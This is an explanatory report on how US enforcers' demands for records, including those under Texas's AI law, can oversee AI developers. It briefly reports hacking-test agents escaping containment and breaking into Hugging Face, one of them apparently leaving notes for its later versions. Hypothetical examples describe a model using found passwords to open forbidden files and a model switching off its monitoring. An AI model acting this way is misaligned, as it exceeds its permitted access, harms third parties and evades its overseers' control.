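# Overseeing AI developers through investigators' demands for records instead of rules set in advance

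## What is an enforcement information demand, and how does it differ from a rule set in advance?

An enforcement information demand ("demand" for short) is a legally binding order to hand over records or answer questions during an investigation. In the United States, demands come mainly from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law; the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors; and the state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that on October 14, 2026, the FTC sent demands of more than fifty pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that build large AI models. The agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies.

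Some governments set AI developers few duties in advance and rely on demands for information, made after a complaint or an incident, to find out what a company knew. The other approach is the up-front rule, a duty that applies before anyone has complained, such as publishing a safety plan, filing a report or passing a test. Two American filing requirements work this way, and neither depends on suspicion of wrongdoing. Companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Department of Justice and wait a set number of days before closing the deal, as the FTC (2025) explains in an overview of its powers. Drug makers must file certain agreements between brand-name and generic manufacturers within ten business days of signing them.

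General prohibitions apply under either approach. The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, so a developer that lies to its customers about a model's safety breaks the law whether or not anyone is investigating. But the ban does not require the developer to tell anyone what its tests found. The FTC may write more specific rules against such practices, but before it starts, it must have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent". A fault that one laboratory has seen in one unreleased model would hardly count.

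A law can also combine the two approaches. It can impose a record-keeping duty, which requires a company to make or keep certain records whether or not anyone has asked for them, but leave those records in the company's files until an official requests them. Securities regulation works partly this way. Stockbrokers must keep prescribed books, and the SEC's *Enforcement Manual* (2026) has a heading for document requests to regulated entities, separate from the one for subpoenas. An AI law might require a developer to write a test report before each release, store it for five years and show it on request. The report would then exist, which a demand alone cannot guarantee, but nobody outside the company would read it until someone had a reason to ask.

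### How an investigation runs

Many SEC investigations begin with a complaint or tip from the public, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, and others begin with a whistleblower or a news report. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), the FTC may open an investigation at the request of the President or Congress, on a complaint, or on its own initiative. A person can complain by telephone without becoming a party to the case.

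An incident already in the news sometimes prompts a demand. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a loss-of-control incident, meaning that an AI system acted outside the limits its developer had set and the developer failed to stop it in time. According to the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other attorneys general, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI. The attorneys general based this account on press reports and what the two companies had published.

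They set it out in a preservation demand, a letter telling a company to keep all records relevant to an expected investigation or lawsuit. The letter, dated August 3, listed eleven categories of material, including staff complaints about safeguards and notes that an agent had apparently left for later versions of itself. OpenAI did not have to hand over anything yet. Such a letter carries weight because courts can punish spoliation, which means destroying or losing evidence that one had a duty to keep. For instance, a court can allow an adverse inference, which is an assumption that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it.

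Seventeen days later, Alabama, one of the fifteen states, issued the demand itself. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), an order to produce documents, made sixteen requests and gave OpenAI until September 14 to answer. Some requests were for existing documents. Others required OpenAI to write new answers, describing in detail the safety measures around the test and naming every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of any model testing. A demand can also be for testimony. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that on October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. When the FTC wants testimony from a company rather than from particular individuals, the company picks the witness, who must testify to what the company knows or could reasonably find out, and the answers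 bind the company.

The company and the agency then negotiate the scope of the demand. A company that receives an FTC demand normally has to meet the agency's staff within fourteen days and bring someone who knows its record systems. It might offer to search the files of twenty employees instead of two thousand, or to send incident reports first and emails later. In guidance updated in August 2025, the FTC told businesses that its staff may narrow requests or take them in sequence, and that they will ask for a tolling agreement, which suspends the time limit for filing a lawsuit. A company that still objects has at most twenty days from receiving the demand to petition the FTC to limit or quash it. Filing suspends the deadline for complying with the disputed parts, and the full Commission must rule within forty days. Because the petition and the ruling go on the public record, a company that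 wants to keep an investigation quiet has good reason to settle its objections in the meeting.

The company then produces the records, except those it withholds as privileged. Privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers and work prepared for litigation. For each document withheld, the FTC expects a log entry giving the date, authors, recipients and factual basis for the claim, so the enforcer learns that the document exists but not what is in it. The responsible lawyer must attest to the log, and someone must swear that the production is complete. Alabama went further and told OpenAI to account for any relevant document that no longer existed, including who destroyed it, when, how and why.

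If a company refuses a demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court for an order, and a company that defies the order is in contempt. Courts decide how far a demand may reach and which privilege claims survive. The FTC cites two recent disputes as warnings. A court ordered Match, the owner of the dating site OkCupid, to produce documents it had improperly withheld. Another court sanctioned Amazon, partly for withholding documents that an FTC demand covered; a company lawyer had signed an inaccurate certificate of compliance. The FTC chose these examples because it won, so they are poor evidence of how often companies withhold records without anyone noticing.

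An investigation can end in a lawsuit. If the FTC has reason to believe that a company broke the law, it can bring a case before its own administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction. The SEC may first send a Wells notice, which sets out the proposed charges and invites a reply. Many cases end in settlement instead. At the FTC, a company can accept an order without admitting liability. Either agency may also close an investigation without taking action.

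### Who sees the records, and when

For most of this time only the company and the enforcer see the records. In its questions and answers for businesses, the FTC promises not to release them under the Freedom of Information Act or tell consumers, competitors or the press about the investigation. Its staff may show documents to their experts and potential witnesses, and Congress and other law enforcement agencies can ask for them. The SEC will neither confirm nor deny that an investigation exists until it brings charges. *Investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission* gives two reasons for this: a public announcement might lead someone to destroy documents, and it could damage the reputation of firms that turn out to have done nothing wrong.

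The public is most likely to see the records if the enforcer sues and quotes them in its complaint or offers them as evidence. Even then, the FTC notifies the company so that it can ask a judge to keep them sealed. A settlement reveals less. The FTC publishes the proposed order for thirty days of comment, but without a trial most of the underlying records stay in the agency's files. Many SEC cases also settle without a trial, according to the SEC's *How Investigations Work* (2013). If an agency closes an investigation without announcing it, the public may never learn that it took place.

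Enforcers have been less discreet about AI. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced the subpoena to OpenAI four days after issuing it and posted the full text online. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had issued the October demands (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). This publicity lets outsiders see the enforcer's questions, which are informative in themselves, but not the company's answers.

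### The main American instruments

A US agency or a state attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand (CID) before any lawsuit, without first asking a judge. A CID can cover documents, physical objects, testimony and written answers. It is the FTC's only compulsory tool for investigating unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC first passes a resolution authorising compulsory demands, and then any one commissioner can sign a CID.

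Section 6(b) of the FTC Act gives the agency a broader power to order companies to file written reports about their business and practices as part of a study, with no particular violation in mind, and to publish parts of what it learns. These studies are a borderline case under the definition used here because the FTC can order one before anything has gone wrong.

State attorneys general issue civil investigative demands (CIDs) or subpoenas, usually under their consumer protection statutes. Alabama used its deceptive trade practices law against OpenAI, and Texas has an AI law that relies on CIDs.

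SEC staff may ask for documents informally, but they need a formal order of investigation to issue subpoenas. The Commission used to let its head of enforcement approve these orders, but since March 2025 the full Commission has had to vote on them, according to Arnold & Porter's *What You Need to Know About the SEC's Enforcement Manual Update* (2026).

Discovery, the exchange of evidence between the parties once a lawsuit has begun, is open to private plaintiffs as well as governments. *Discovery as Regulation* (Zambrano, 2020) argues that it extends agencies' subpoena power, because Congress leaves the enforcement of many statutes to private lawsuits. One example in the paper is a 2005 case in which Disney shareholders challenged a $140 million award to a departing executive. The case produced 9,000 pages of transcripts. Disney won, but its board and those of several other companies reformed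 their governance because of what the documents had shown. OpenAI now faces discovery from governments as well, because a group of state attorneys general sued it on the day the FTC sent its October demands. They allege that the company misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

### Six steps from a hazard to an enforcer

With any of these instruments, a demand reveals a hazard only if six things happen. An invented AI lab can illustrate them.

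1. *The company finds the hazard.* The lab tries an unreleased model on 200 simulated office tasks. In three of them the model picks up a password it came across and uses it to open files it had no permission to read. Had the lab run only twenty tasks, it would have missed a behaviour this rare (1.5% of tasks) about three times out of four.
2. *Someone writes it down.* The engineer who notices can file a report with the transcripts attached, or just mention it on a call. Investigators can still get at an unwritten finding through testimony, but they have to question the right person, and that person has to remember.
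3. *The company keeps the record.* Suppose the lab deletes test logs after ninety days and in the spring has no reason to expect an investigation. The transcripts from March are gone by the end of June, quite lawfully, and a preservation demand in August comes too late.
4. *The enforcer asks for it.* Someone outside needs a reason to look at this lab at all, and then has to word the request widely enough. Alabama asked OpenAI for documents on other "unauthorized intrusions" by its models. Faced with the same words, the lab's lawyers could argue that a break-in inside a simulation does not count.
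5. *The company hands it over.* The lawyers may claim privilege if they commissioned the report themselves. Or the bargaining over scope may have limited the search to released models, which leaves this one out.
6. *The enforcer understands it.* The finding might arrive as one line of a spreadsheet, "credential reuse, 3/200", among 40,000 pages. An investigator has to recognise it as safety-relevant information, meaning facts not already public that would change an informed outsider's view of the risk of serious harm.

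The chances of success at each step multiply. If each of the six steps had a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the enforcer would understand the hazard only about 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). The 90% is made up, and the real figures surely differ from step to step, but the overall chance can't exceed that of the least likely step. If a lab runs the right test one time in ten, even skilled investigators can't reach the finding more often than that. The company also largely controls whether it tests, writes down the results and keeps the records, and these steps usually happen before any enforcer takes an interest. A rule set in advance can directly require the lab to test or to keep records, and a duty to report removes the need for anyone to ask. A demand can affect these steps only indirectly, through what the company expects an enforcer to ask for later.

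## How does Texas's AI law rely on demands?

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) leaves the first three of those steps (finding a hazard, writing it down and keeping the record) almost entirely to the company. Legislators passed it as House Bill 149, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in Texas or does business there. Its definition of AI covers a bank's credit-scoring software as well as a chatbot.

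The Act contains hardly any up-front rules for private companies. Health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment. Companies that join a state testing programme, called a sandbox, must send the state quarterly reports on performance and risks. In return, the state waives some other regulations for up to 36 months. Joining is voluntary, and in May 2026 the state had yet to publicise a standard way to apply, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's chapter in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The state learns about systems outside the sandbox by requesting information from the companies.

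### What the Act prohibits

Almost every ban on private companies depends on what the company meant to do. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* forbids developing or deploying a system in a way that "intentionally aims" to get people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It also forbids building one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and figures showing that a system treats one group worse than another do not prove that intent by themselves. Two bans require "sole intent", which is even harder to prove. One covers systems meant to impair constitutional rights, and the other systems for making child sexual abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes. A company also may not intentionally build a chatbot that has sexual conversations while posing as a child. The bans on social scoring and on some uses of biometric data apply to government bodies, although a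 breach of the state's older biometric privacy law also counts as a violation.

These bans limit what a demand can be used for, because the attorney general may issue one only "to determine if a violation has occurred". For the July break-in at Hugging Face to fall under the Act, for example, a complaint would have to allege something like a plan by OpenAI to have its agents encourage a person to commit a crime. The Act does not ban running a hacking test with careless containment, or releasing a model without checking whether it can help someone design a pathogen.

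### From a complaint to a demand

Section 552.102 requires the attorney general to run an online form for consumer complaints. If a complaint sent through the form alleges a violation, the attorney general may issue a civil investigative demand (CID) under section 552.103. Ferraro and Saber (2025) point out in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that a single unsworn complaint is enough and that the attorney general needs no reasonable suspicion.

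The form is for "consumers", whom the Act defines as Texas residents acting in an individual or household capacity, not in the course of their jobs. It isn't meant for a safety engineer in San Francisco who has watched a model fail a test. A friend in Houston could fill in the form for the engineer, so the restriction may not stop many determined people. It has more effect on which hazards prompt complaints, because users see what a chatbot told them but not what an unreleased model did in a laboratory.

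The Texas attorney general had until September 1, 2026, eight months after the Act took effect, to put the complaint form online. Another clause excuses state agencies from new duties in any year when the legislature has not funded them. By June 2026 the attorney general's office was accepting AI complaints through its privacy form. According to the form's instructions, complaints are open to the public, and a complaint number does not mean the office has opened an investigation.

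The Act borrows its procedure for demands from Texas antitrust law, as set out in the Texas Legislature's *Civil Investigative Demands* (2023). The attorney general must name the legal provisions that the company may have broken. As with an FTC demand, someone must swear that the company has handed over all the records demanded. Hiding, destroying or falsifying records to evade a demand is a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in jail, or both.

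### The eight kinds of information

Suppose a father in Lubbock complains that a companion chatbot encouraged his daughter to hurt herself, and alleges that the company designed it to do so. The company trained the model itself. The attorney general sends the company a demand covering all eight items on the Act's list.

| Item | Subject | What the Act allows the attorney general to request | What the company might send |
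|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose, intended use, setting and benefits | A high-level description | "A companion for lonely adults, sold by subscription" |
| 2 | Training data | A description of the type of data | Web text, licensed books, past user chats |
| 3 | Inputs | A high-level description of the categories | Typed messages and the age given at sign-up |
| 4 | Outputs | A high-level description | Conversational text |
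| 5 | Performance | Any metrics the company uses | Session length, user ratings, a self-harm test if it runs one |
| 6 | Limitations | Any that are known | "Safeguards weaken in long conversations", if it knows this |
| 7 | Monitoring and safeguards after release | A high-level description | A keyword filter and a link to a crisis line |
| 8 | Anything else relevant | Documentation "reasonably necessary" for the investigation | Design memos, transcripts, test results, staff emails |

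Items 1, 3, 4 and 7 require a "high-level description". The company has to write these answers itself, so it can't avoid them by saying that no such document exists. But a paragraph for each would probably be enough, and much of it could come from the company's website. Item 2 lacks the words "high-level", but it requires only the type of data. Ferraro and Saber advise companies to keep answers to the list ready and up to date, so an investigator may well receive text that lawyers polished long before the complaint.

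Items 5 and 6 cover more of what the company has learned. If its engineers measured how often the chatbot talks users out of self-harm, that counts as a metric under item 5. If they noticed that the safeguards fail after two hours of conversation, that is a known limitation under item 6. But both items depend on what the company has checked. A company that measures only session length and user ratings can list just those two.

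In a serious investigation, the attorney general would rely mostly on the catch-all in item 8. Without it, the attorney general would learn what the chatbot is for and roughly how it works, but would see none of the company's internal arguments about it. Because the violation depends on intent, emails about why the company made the chatbot so agreeable are plainly relevant, as are earlier complaints about self-harm and the results of any tests on the subject. The company's records may also include a reassuring statement of purpose, since law firms have told clients to write one, as in Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*.

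There is a good deal the company could truthfully say it does not have:

- It might never have tested the chatbot in long conversations, or with users who say they are in distress.
- It might keep no log of incidents, only a support inbox that nobody sorts.
- It might have deleted the daughter's conversations after thirty days, before anyone complained.
- It might have released the chatbot without writing a risk assessment.

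The Act does not require companies to have any of these records. The sworn certificate covers the records a company has, so a company with none can answer the demand fully by saying so.

If the same company had tested whether its model could write malware, a dangerous capability, and found that it could, the demand probably wouldn't cover the results. Skill at writing malware isn't a "limitation" in any ordinary sense. The score might count as a performance metric under item 5, but the company could reply that it evaluates the companion product by other measures. It could also object under item 8 that malware has nothing to do with self-harm. The attorney general would have a better claim to the results if a complaint alleged that the company intended its model to encourage crime.

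The company would hand over the part of its incident log that covers users in distress, which bears directly on the complaint. When the two sides negotiate scope, the company could ask to leave out an entry about an agent that escaped its test environment, since that doesn't bear directly on the complaint. An investigator who insisted on the whole log might still get it, because lawyers can interpret "relevant" broadly or narrowly.

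Many chatbots run on a model that another company built. Ferraro and Saber imagine a Texas firm offering an out-of-state developer's model, and conclude that one complaint would let the attorney general send demands to both companies. But the statutory list covers requests to "the person reported through the online mechanism", so a developer the complaint doesn't name would have an argument for refusing.

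### Cure, penalties and defences

If the attorney general concludes that a company has violated the Act, he must notify it in writing and wait 60 days before suing. He can't sue if, within that time, the company fixes the violation, changes its internal policies where necessary, and sends a written statement with documents showing what it did. The documents give the state more records, though the company chooses them to show that it has fixed the problem.

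The public may hear nothing about the fix. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the bill passed by the Texas House would have required the company to notify a new state AI council of the fix and, where technically feasible, to notify the person who complained. The final Act omits both duties.

A company owes $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation it doesn't fix, $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. A full year at the top daily rate comes to $14.6 million. That would ruin a small developer, but it is about a thousandth of one percent of OpenAI's value, which Texas puts at $1.4 trillion. The total could rise a lot if a court counted each affected user as a separate violation.

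The attorney general may not seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. The Act doesn't define "deploy", so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a model that a developer uses only internally.

A company is also not liable if someone else used its system in a prohibited way, or if it discovered the violation through user feedback, its own testing, or following state agencies' guidelines. Testing includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Discovering a violation through an internal review also qualifies if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for generative AI. Ferraro and Saber treat compliance with a framework as a separate defence, but grammatically the statute makes it a condition of the internal-review defence.

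These defences give a developer that expects a demand a reason to run red-team tests and keep the dated results, which may prove that it found the problem itself. It doesn't have to report the problem to anyone, and, oddly, the defence doesn't require fixing it either. The defence also fits poorly with bans that require intent. A company that learns from a test that its chatbot encourages self-harm presumably never intended that, so it hadn't broken the law in the first place.

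Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, except that state licensing agencies can add sanctions after a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended them. Private citizens can't sue under the Act, so it doesn't allow for the private discovery that Zambrano credits with exposing so much in other fields.

### What House Bill 1709 would have required

The first draft of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which legislators introduced as House Bill 1709 in December 2024, relied on rules set in advance. It imposed duties on "high-risk" systems, meaning those that weigh heavily in decisions about matters such as a person's job, loan, housing or medical care. Before supplying such a system to another business, a developer would have had to provide a written report on its limitations and its risks of discrimination. Developers would also have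 had to keep detailed records of the data behind generative models and notify the attorney general in writing of certain risks they discovered, including deceptive manipulation. Businesses using high-risk systems would have had to write an impact assessment every year and keep it for at least three years after they last deployed the system.

Demands would have been harder to issue under the draft than under the final Act, but they could have obtained more. The attorney general would have needed "reasonable cause" to believe that a company was breaking the law. The Texas Legislature's *Investigative Authority* provision sets the same threshold in the state's privacy statute. He could then have asked for an assessment that the draft required the company to have. Under the final Act, a complaint from one resident is enough to issue a demand, but the company may have nothing on file.

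The list in section 552.103 repeats much of the draft's impact assessment. It keeps purpose, inputs, outputs, metrics, known limitations and monitoring, but adds "high-level" before several of them. Legislators left out the analysis of discrimination risks and the steps taken against them. They also left out the description of cybersecurity measures and threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack or abuse a system), which would be the most important omission for an investigator interested in severe harm.

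It is also unclear how much item 5 covers, because the draft required developers to report both the metrics they used and how the system performed on them, while the final Act mentions only metrics. A company's lawyers could argue that the company has to name its tests but not give the scores. The attorney general would answer that item 8 covers the scores anyway.

House Bill 1709 would not have revealed much about dangerous capabilities either. Its assessments focused on discrimination, and it exempted many chatbots that only answer questions, as long as they had an acceptable use policy and did not play a large part in important decisions. The bill also required notice to the attorney general within ten days if a high-risk system broke one of its prohibitions, but this duty may never have applied, because the bill's definition of "high-risk" excluded any system that did so.

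The sponsor's statement of intent for House Bill 149 describes protecting the public "while encouraging the safe advancement of AI technology in Texas", but does not explain why legislators dropped the duties. Moore & Van Allen's *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws* describes the outcome as "minimal private-sector burdens". Legislators may have wanted to spare companies paperwork, but that is a guess based on the result.

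### The first year

Sidley Austin's chapter, last updated May 21, 2026, reported no enforcement actions under the Act. No demand under section 552.103 appears to have become public since then. This is weak evidence that the power has not been used, because the attorney general does not have to announce a demand, and the form that triggers one was not due until September.

The Texas demands about AI that became public relied on other laws. In August 2025, before the Act took effect, Attorney General Ken Paxton sent CIDs to two chatbot developers that he suspected of passing off their products as mental health care, according to Hudson Cook's *Texas AG Opens Investigation Into AI Developers for Allegedly Misleading Children*. In May 2026, with the Act in force, he sent one to Meta about its AI glasses. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* describes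 that demand as an inquiry into whether Meta had deceived its customers. While investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, Paxton also demanded records about its app from Google and Apple, as Texas Border Business reported. The AI Act's list would not have helped him get those records, because the demands did not depend on suspecting Google or Apple of anything.

The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act is the older and more flexible tool. Under the Texas Legislature's *Civil Investigative Demand* (2025), the consumer protection division can demand documents whenever it believes someone may hold material relevant to an investigation of a possible violation. It doesn't have to wait for a complaint through a particular form. Kelley Drye's *AG Watch* (2026) reports that the Texas Supreme Court has upheld this power, and Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026)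 found that Paxton's use of the statute was accelerating.

Texas relied on that statute again when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 23, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) lists one count for deceptive trade practices and one under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act, a child safety law, but none under the AI Act. The state alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe even though the chatbot promoted self-harm, and that the free version has no age check. OpenAI responded that it works with experts to improve its safeguards and wants policies "that apply to the entire AI industry" (Smalley, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, 2026).

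The AI Act would have been difficult to use in this case. Texas would have had to give OpenAI 60 days to fix the problem first, and to prove that the company intentionally aimed ChatGPT at encouraging self-harm. A deception claim depends on whether OpenAI's statements to customers matched what its product did. By choosing that claim, Texas accepted a lower maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation, compared with as much as $200,000 under the AI Act.

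*Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reported that Paxton also asked the court for an injunction barring OpenAI from releasing any new model in Texas until an outside evaluator had approved it. If the court agreed, OpenAI, but not its competitors, would face a rule set in advance that is stricter than anything in House Bill 1709.

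## What may an enforcer demand, and how can a developer resist?

A developer can refuse a demand and let a judge decide, but American courts usually side with the enforcer. The federal test comes from the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *United States v. Morton Salt*. The FTC had told salt producers to file detailed reports proving that they were obeying an earlier order, and the producers called this a fishing expedition. The Court sided with the FTC and set three conditions: the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be "reasonably relevant". The agency needn't suspect anyone of breaking the law, because it may investigate just to assure itself that nobody has.

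These conditions are easy to meet. A demand for "everything about AI safety" would probably be too indefinite, but a demand for every report since January 2025 of an agent opening files without permission would not. The agency also defines the subject of its own investigation, so it largely determines what counts as relevant. Judges hesitate to test the suspicion behind a demand because an investigator can rarely prove what is in a company's files before reading them. If the enforcer later sues, the company can still argue that it did nothing wrong. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, says that courts rarely refuse to enforce an agency's subpoena and that it is "almost unheard of" for a court to block one before the agency seeks enforcement.

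### Reasonable belief in Texas

Texas courts apply their own test to demands under the state's consumer protection law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Supreme Court of Texas set out that test on March 13, 2026, in *Office of the Attorney General v. PFLAG, Inc.*

PFLAG, a nonprofit that supports LGBTQ people and their families, joined a lawsuit in 2023 against Texas's ban on gender-transition treatments for minors. Its director swore in an affidavit that families had been asking for "alternative avenues to maintain care in Texas". Paxton's office suspected that some doctors were still giving the banned treatments and billing insurers for something else. It took the affidavit as a hint that PFLAG might know about this, and in February 2024 it demanded the documents behind the director's statement. PFLAG replied that the families had asked only about lawful care. The trial judge accepted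 that explanation and blocked most of the demand without looking at the documents.

The higher court reversed the decision. It held that the attorney general needs only a reasonable basis for believing that the recipient may have relevant material ("belief—not proof"). If a reasonable person could share that belief, a judge may not block the demand merely because the documents seem unlikely to help. The recipient cannot defeat the demand by saying that its files contain nothing useful. PFLAG had to answer five of the seven requests, with members' names removed, though it could still claim privilege over individual documents. The court did not enforce the other two, for bylaws and chapter agreements, because Paxton's office had not explained why those documents mattered. Kelley Drye's lawyers concluded that the ruling "raised the bar for early CID challenges".

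An AI developer's own safety publications could justify a demand under this standard. Suppose a lab reports that an unreleased model sometimes switched off its monitoring during tests. An attorney general investigating the lab's safety claims could reasonably believe that the lab holds transcripts of those tests. The lab would have a slightly better argument against the demand than PFLAG, which the court faulted for relying on the affidavit in a public lawsuit. Still, a lab that publishes nothing gives investigators less evidence to justify a demand.

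### Can consumer protection law reach an unreleased model?

A developer's most interesting objection rests on the first *Morton Salt* condition. Consumer protection law forbids deceiving people in trade, and nobody has bought or used an unreleased model. A developer could therefore argue that its tests of such a model fall outside a consumer protection office's authority.

The enforcer's best answer is to point to the developer's public claims. If a company advertises that it tests every model thoroughly and fixes what it finds, the test results show whether that is true. Law360 reports that Texas claims the power to pursue deceptive statements even if no consumer relied on them; its lawsuit against the gaming platform Roblox cites a blog post from 2009. The *PFLAG* ruling also supports the enforcer's case. PFLAG did not treat patients or bill insurers, but its documents were relevant enough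 because they could help identify doctors who did. By the same reasoning, tests of an unreleased model could be relevant if a product already on sale uses the same safeguards.

No court appears to have decided the question for AI. Alabama's subpoena about OpenAI's escaped agents, issued under a deceptive trade practices law, could have tested it. The enforcer's case would be weakest for a model that a company uses only internally and has never described publicly, though such a model could cause a serious incident.

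Companies have tried related objections against Texas. TikTok argued that people who use its free app are not "consumers" under the statute, but an appeals court turned down its petition in January 2026. Google had more success objecting to jurisdiction. In January 2025 a Texas appeals court agreed that the state could not sue it there merely because employees elsewhere had directed the allegedly misleading statements, though Google later settled. The Law360 article was written at a firm that represented Google in the case. Both disputes were about lawsuits, and a judge might allow a demand for records where a lawsuit would fail.

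### Burden and trade secrets

A company can also object that a demand is too burdensome. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, enforced subpoenas for gas producers' records of their reserves. It held that companies should expect some burden, and that a company objecting to a subpoena must show that complying would seriously disrupt its normal business. A large AI developer would struggle to show that producing a few hundred incident reports would do so. It would have a stronger case against a request for every transcript its agents had ever produced, but it would probably still have to run a narrower search or provide a sample, which might miss a rare failure.

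Trade secrets are a better reason to keep records from the public than from an investigator. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), tobacco companies defeated a Massachusetts law that required them to give the state the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The federal appeals court in Boston objected that the state could then publish the lists, destroying the secrets' value without compensating the companies. Investigative demands usually come with confidentiality rules that address this objection. In Texas, the attorney general may not show the documents to anyone outside the authorised staff without the company's consent, unless enforcing the consumer protection law requires it.

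An investigator seldom needs a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to learn what a developer knew about a hazard, because a test report would usually be enough. Developers might fairly worry that a state office would not protect the weights as well as they do, but they could ask to show the most sensitive material on their own premises.

### Privilege

Attorney-client privilege can allow a developer to withhold a document from the enforcer altogether. The leading case is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug company, learned that a subsidiary might have bribed foreign officials, and its lawyers sent managers a questionnaire about the payments. When the tax authorities demanded the answers, the US Supreme Court ruled that the company could withhold them, because employees had given the information so that the lawyers could advise the company. But privilege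 covers only what employees tell the lawyers, not the facts themselves, so the government could still ask the same managers under oath whether they had paid anyone.

In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), the D.C. Circuit applied attorney-client privilege to internal investigations. A whistleblower had accused the military contractor of defrauding the government in Iraq and wanted its internal reports. The trial judge ordered the company to hand them over, reasoning that federal rules and its own policy required the investigation, so it would have investigated even if it hadn't wanted legal advice. The appeals court reversed. It held that legal advice needed to be only "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation, and that it did not matter that non-lawyers had done most of the interviews on the lawyers' behalf.

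Suppose an agent escapes its test environment and the lab's chief lawyer orders an investigation. Under *Kellogg Brown & Root*, the lab could probably withhold the interview notes and the lawyers' report on what went wrong. It would have to produce the agent's logs, the engineers' messages from that night and any earlier test that showed the same behaviour. The enforcer's investigators could reconstruct most of the event from these records, but they would have to repeat the analysis. If only the lawyers' report clearly explains why the safeguards failed, the investigators may never find that explanation.

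Other courts protect less. The federal appeals court for California, where several of the largest AI developers are based, protects a communication only if its primary purpose was legal advice, under its 2021 ruling in *In re Grand Jury*. The US Supreme Court agreed to review that case but dismissed it in 2023 without choosing a test. Courts have also refused to protect reports that a company would have commissioned anyway for business reasons. After hackers broke into the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers hired a security firm to write a report. For that reason, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing. Privilege also does not protect advice that a client used to further a crime or fraud, an exception at issue in a dispute over Meta's research on children.

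### Free speech and retaliation

The successful challenges of the past two years have mostly relied on the First Amendment, which protects speech and association. In November 2023, Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors conservative media, reported that Elon Musk's social network X had placed companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X sued Media Matters four days later. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into the nonprofit the same day, and soon afterwards demanded records about its funding, its reporting and its contacts with X employees. In *Media Matters for America v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking that demand. Paxton had not disputed in the trial court that the demand was retaliation.

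In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a demand of its own, with twenty categories of records. It left out the legally required statement of which violation the agency was investigating. Normally the target of an FTC demand can't challenge it in court until the agency asks a judge to enforce it. But in the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), two of three judges refused to lift a lower court's order against the demand. Media Matters had evidence that it was already publishing less and that other groups had stopped talking to it, and the FTC might never have gone to court. To win in the end, it would have had to show three things:

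- It had engaged in protected speech.
- The agency's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking again.
- The speech had caused the action.

The judges stressed the unusual facts, which included hostile remarks by senior FTC officials, and warned that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles".

The appeal ended without a final ruling. The FTC withdrew this demand and two similar ones in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). The agency said settlements with advertising companies had resolved the matter. Media Matters accused the agency of trying to avoid a ruling against it, as MediaPost's *FTC Wants To Withdraw Appeal Against Media Matters* reported. The two sides settled in May.

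By then the US Supreme Court had made it easier to get such disputes into federal court. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded the names, addresses and employers of donors to First Choice Women's Resource Centers, an anti-abortion nonprofit. On April 29, 2026, all nine justices agreed that the demand itself injured First Choice by discouraging donors, so the group could sue before any state court had ordered it to comply. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) points out that the Court did not decide whether the demand was lawful. The day after the ruling, New Jersey asked a state court to decide that question, according to a letter from First Choice's lawyers that Townhall published.

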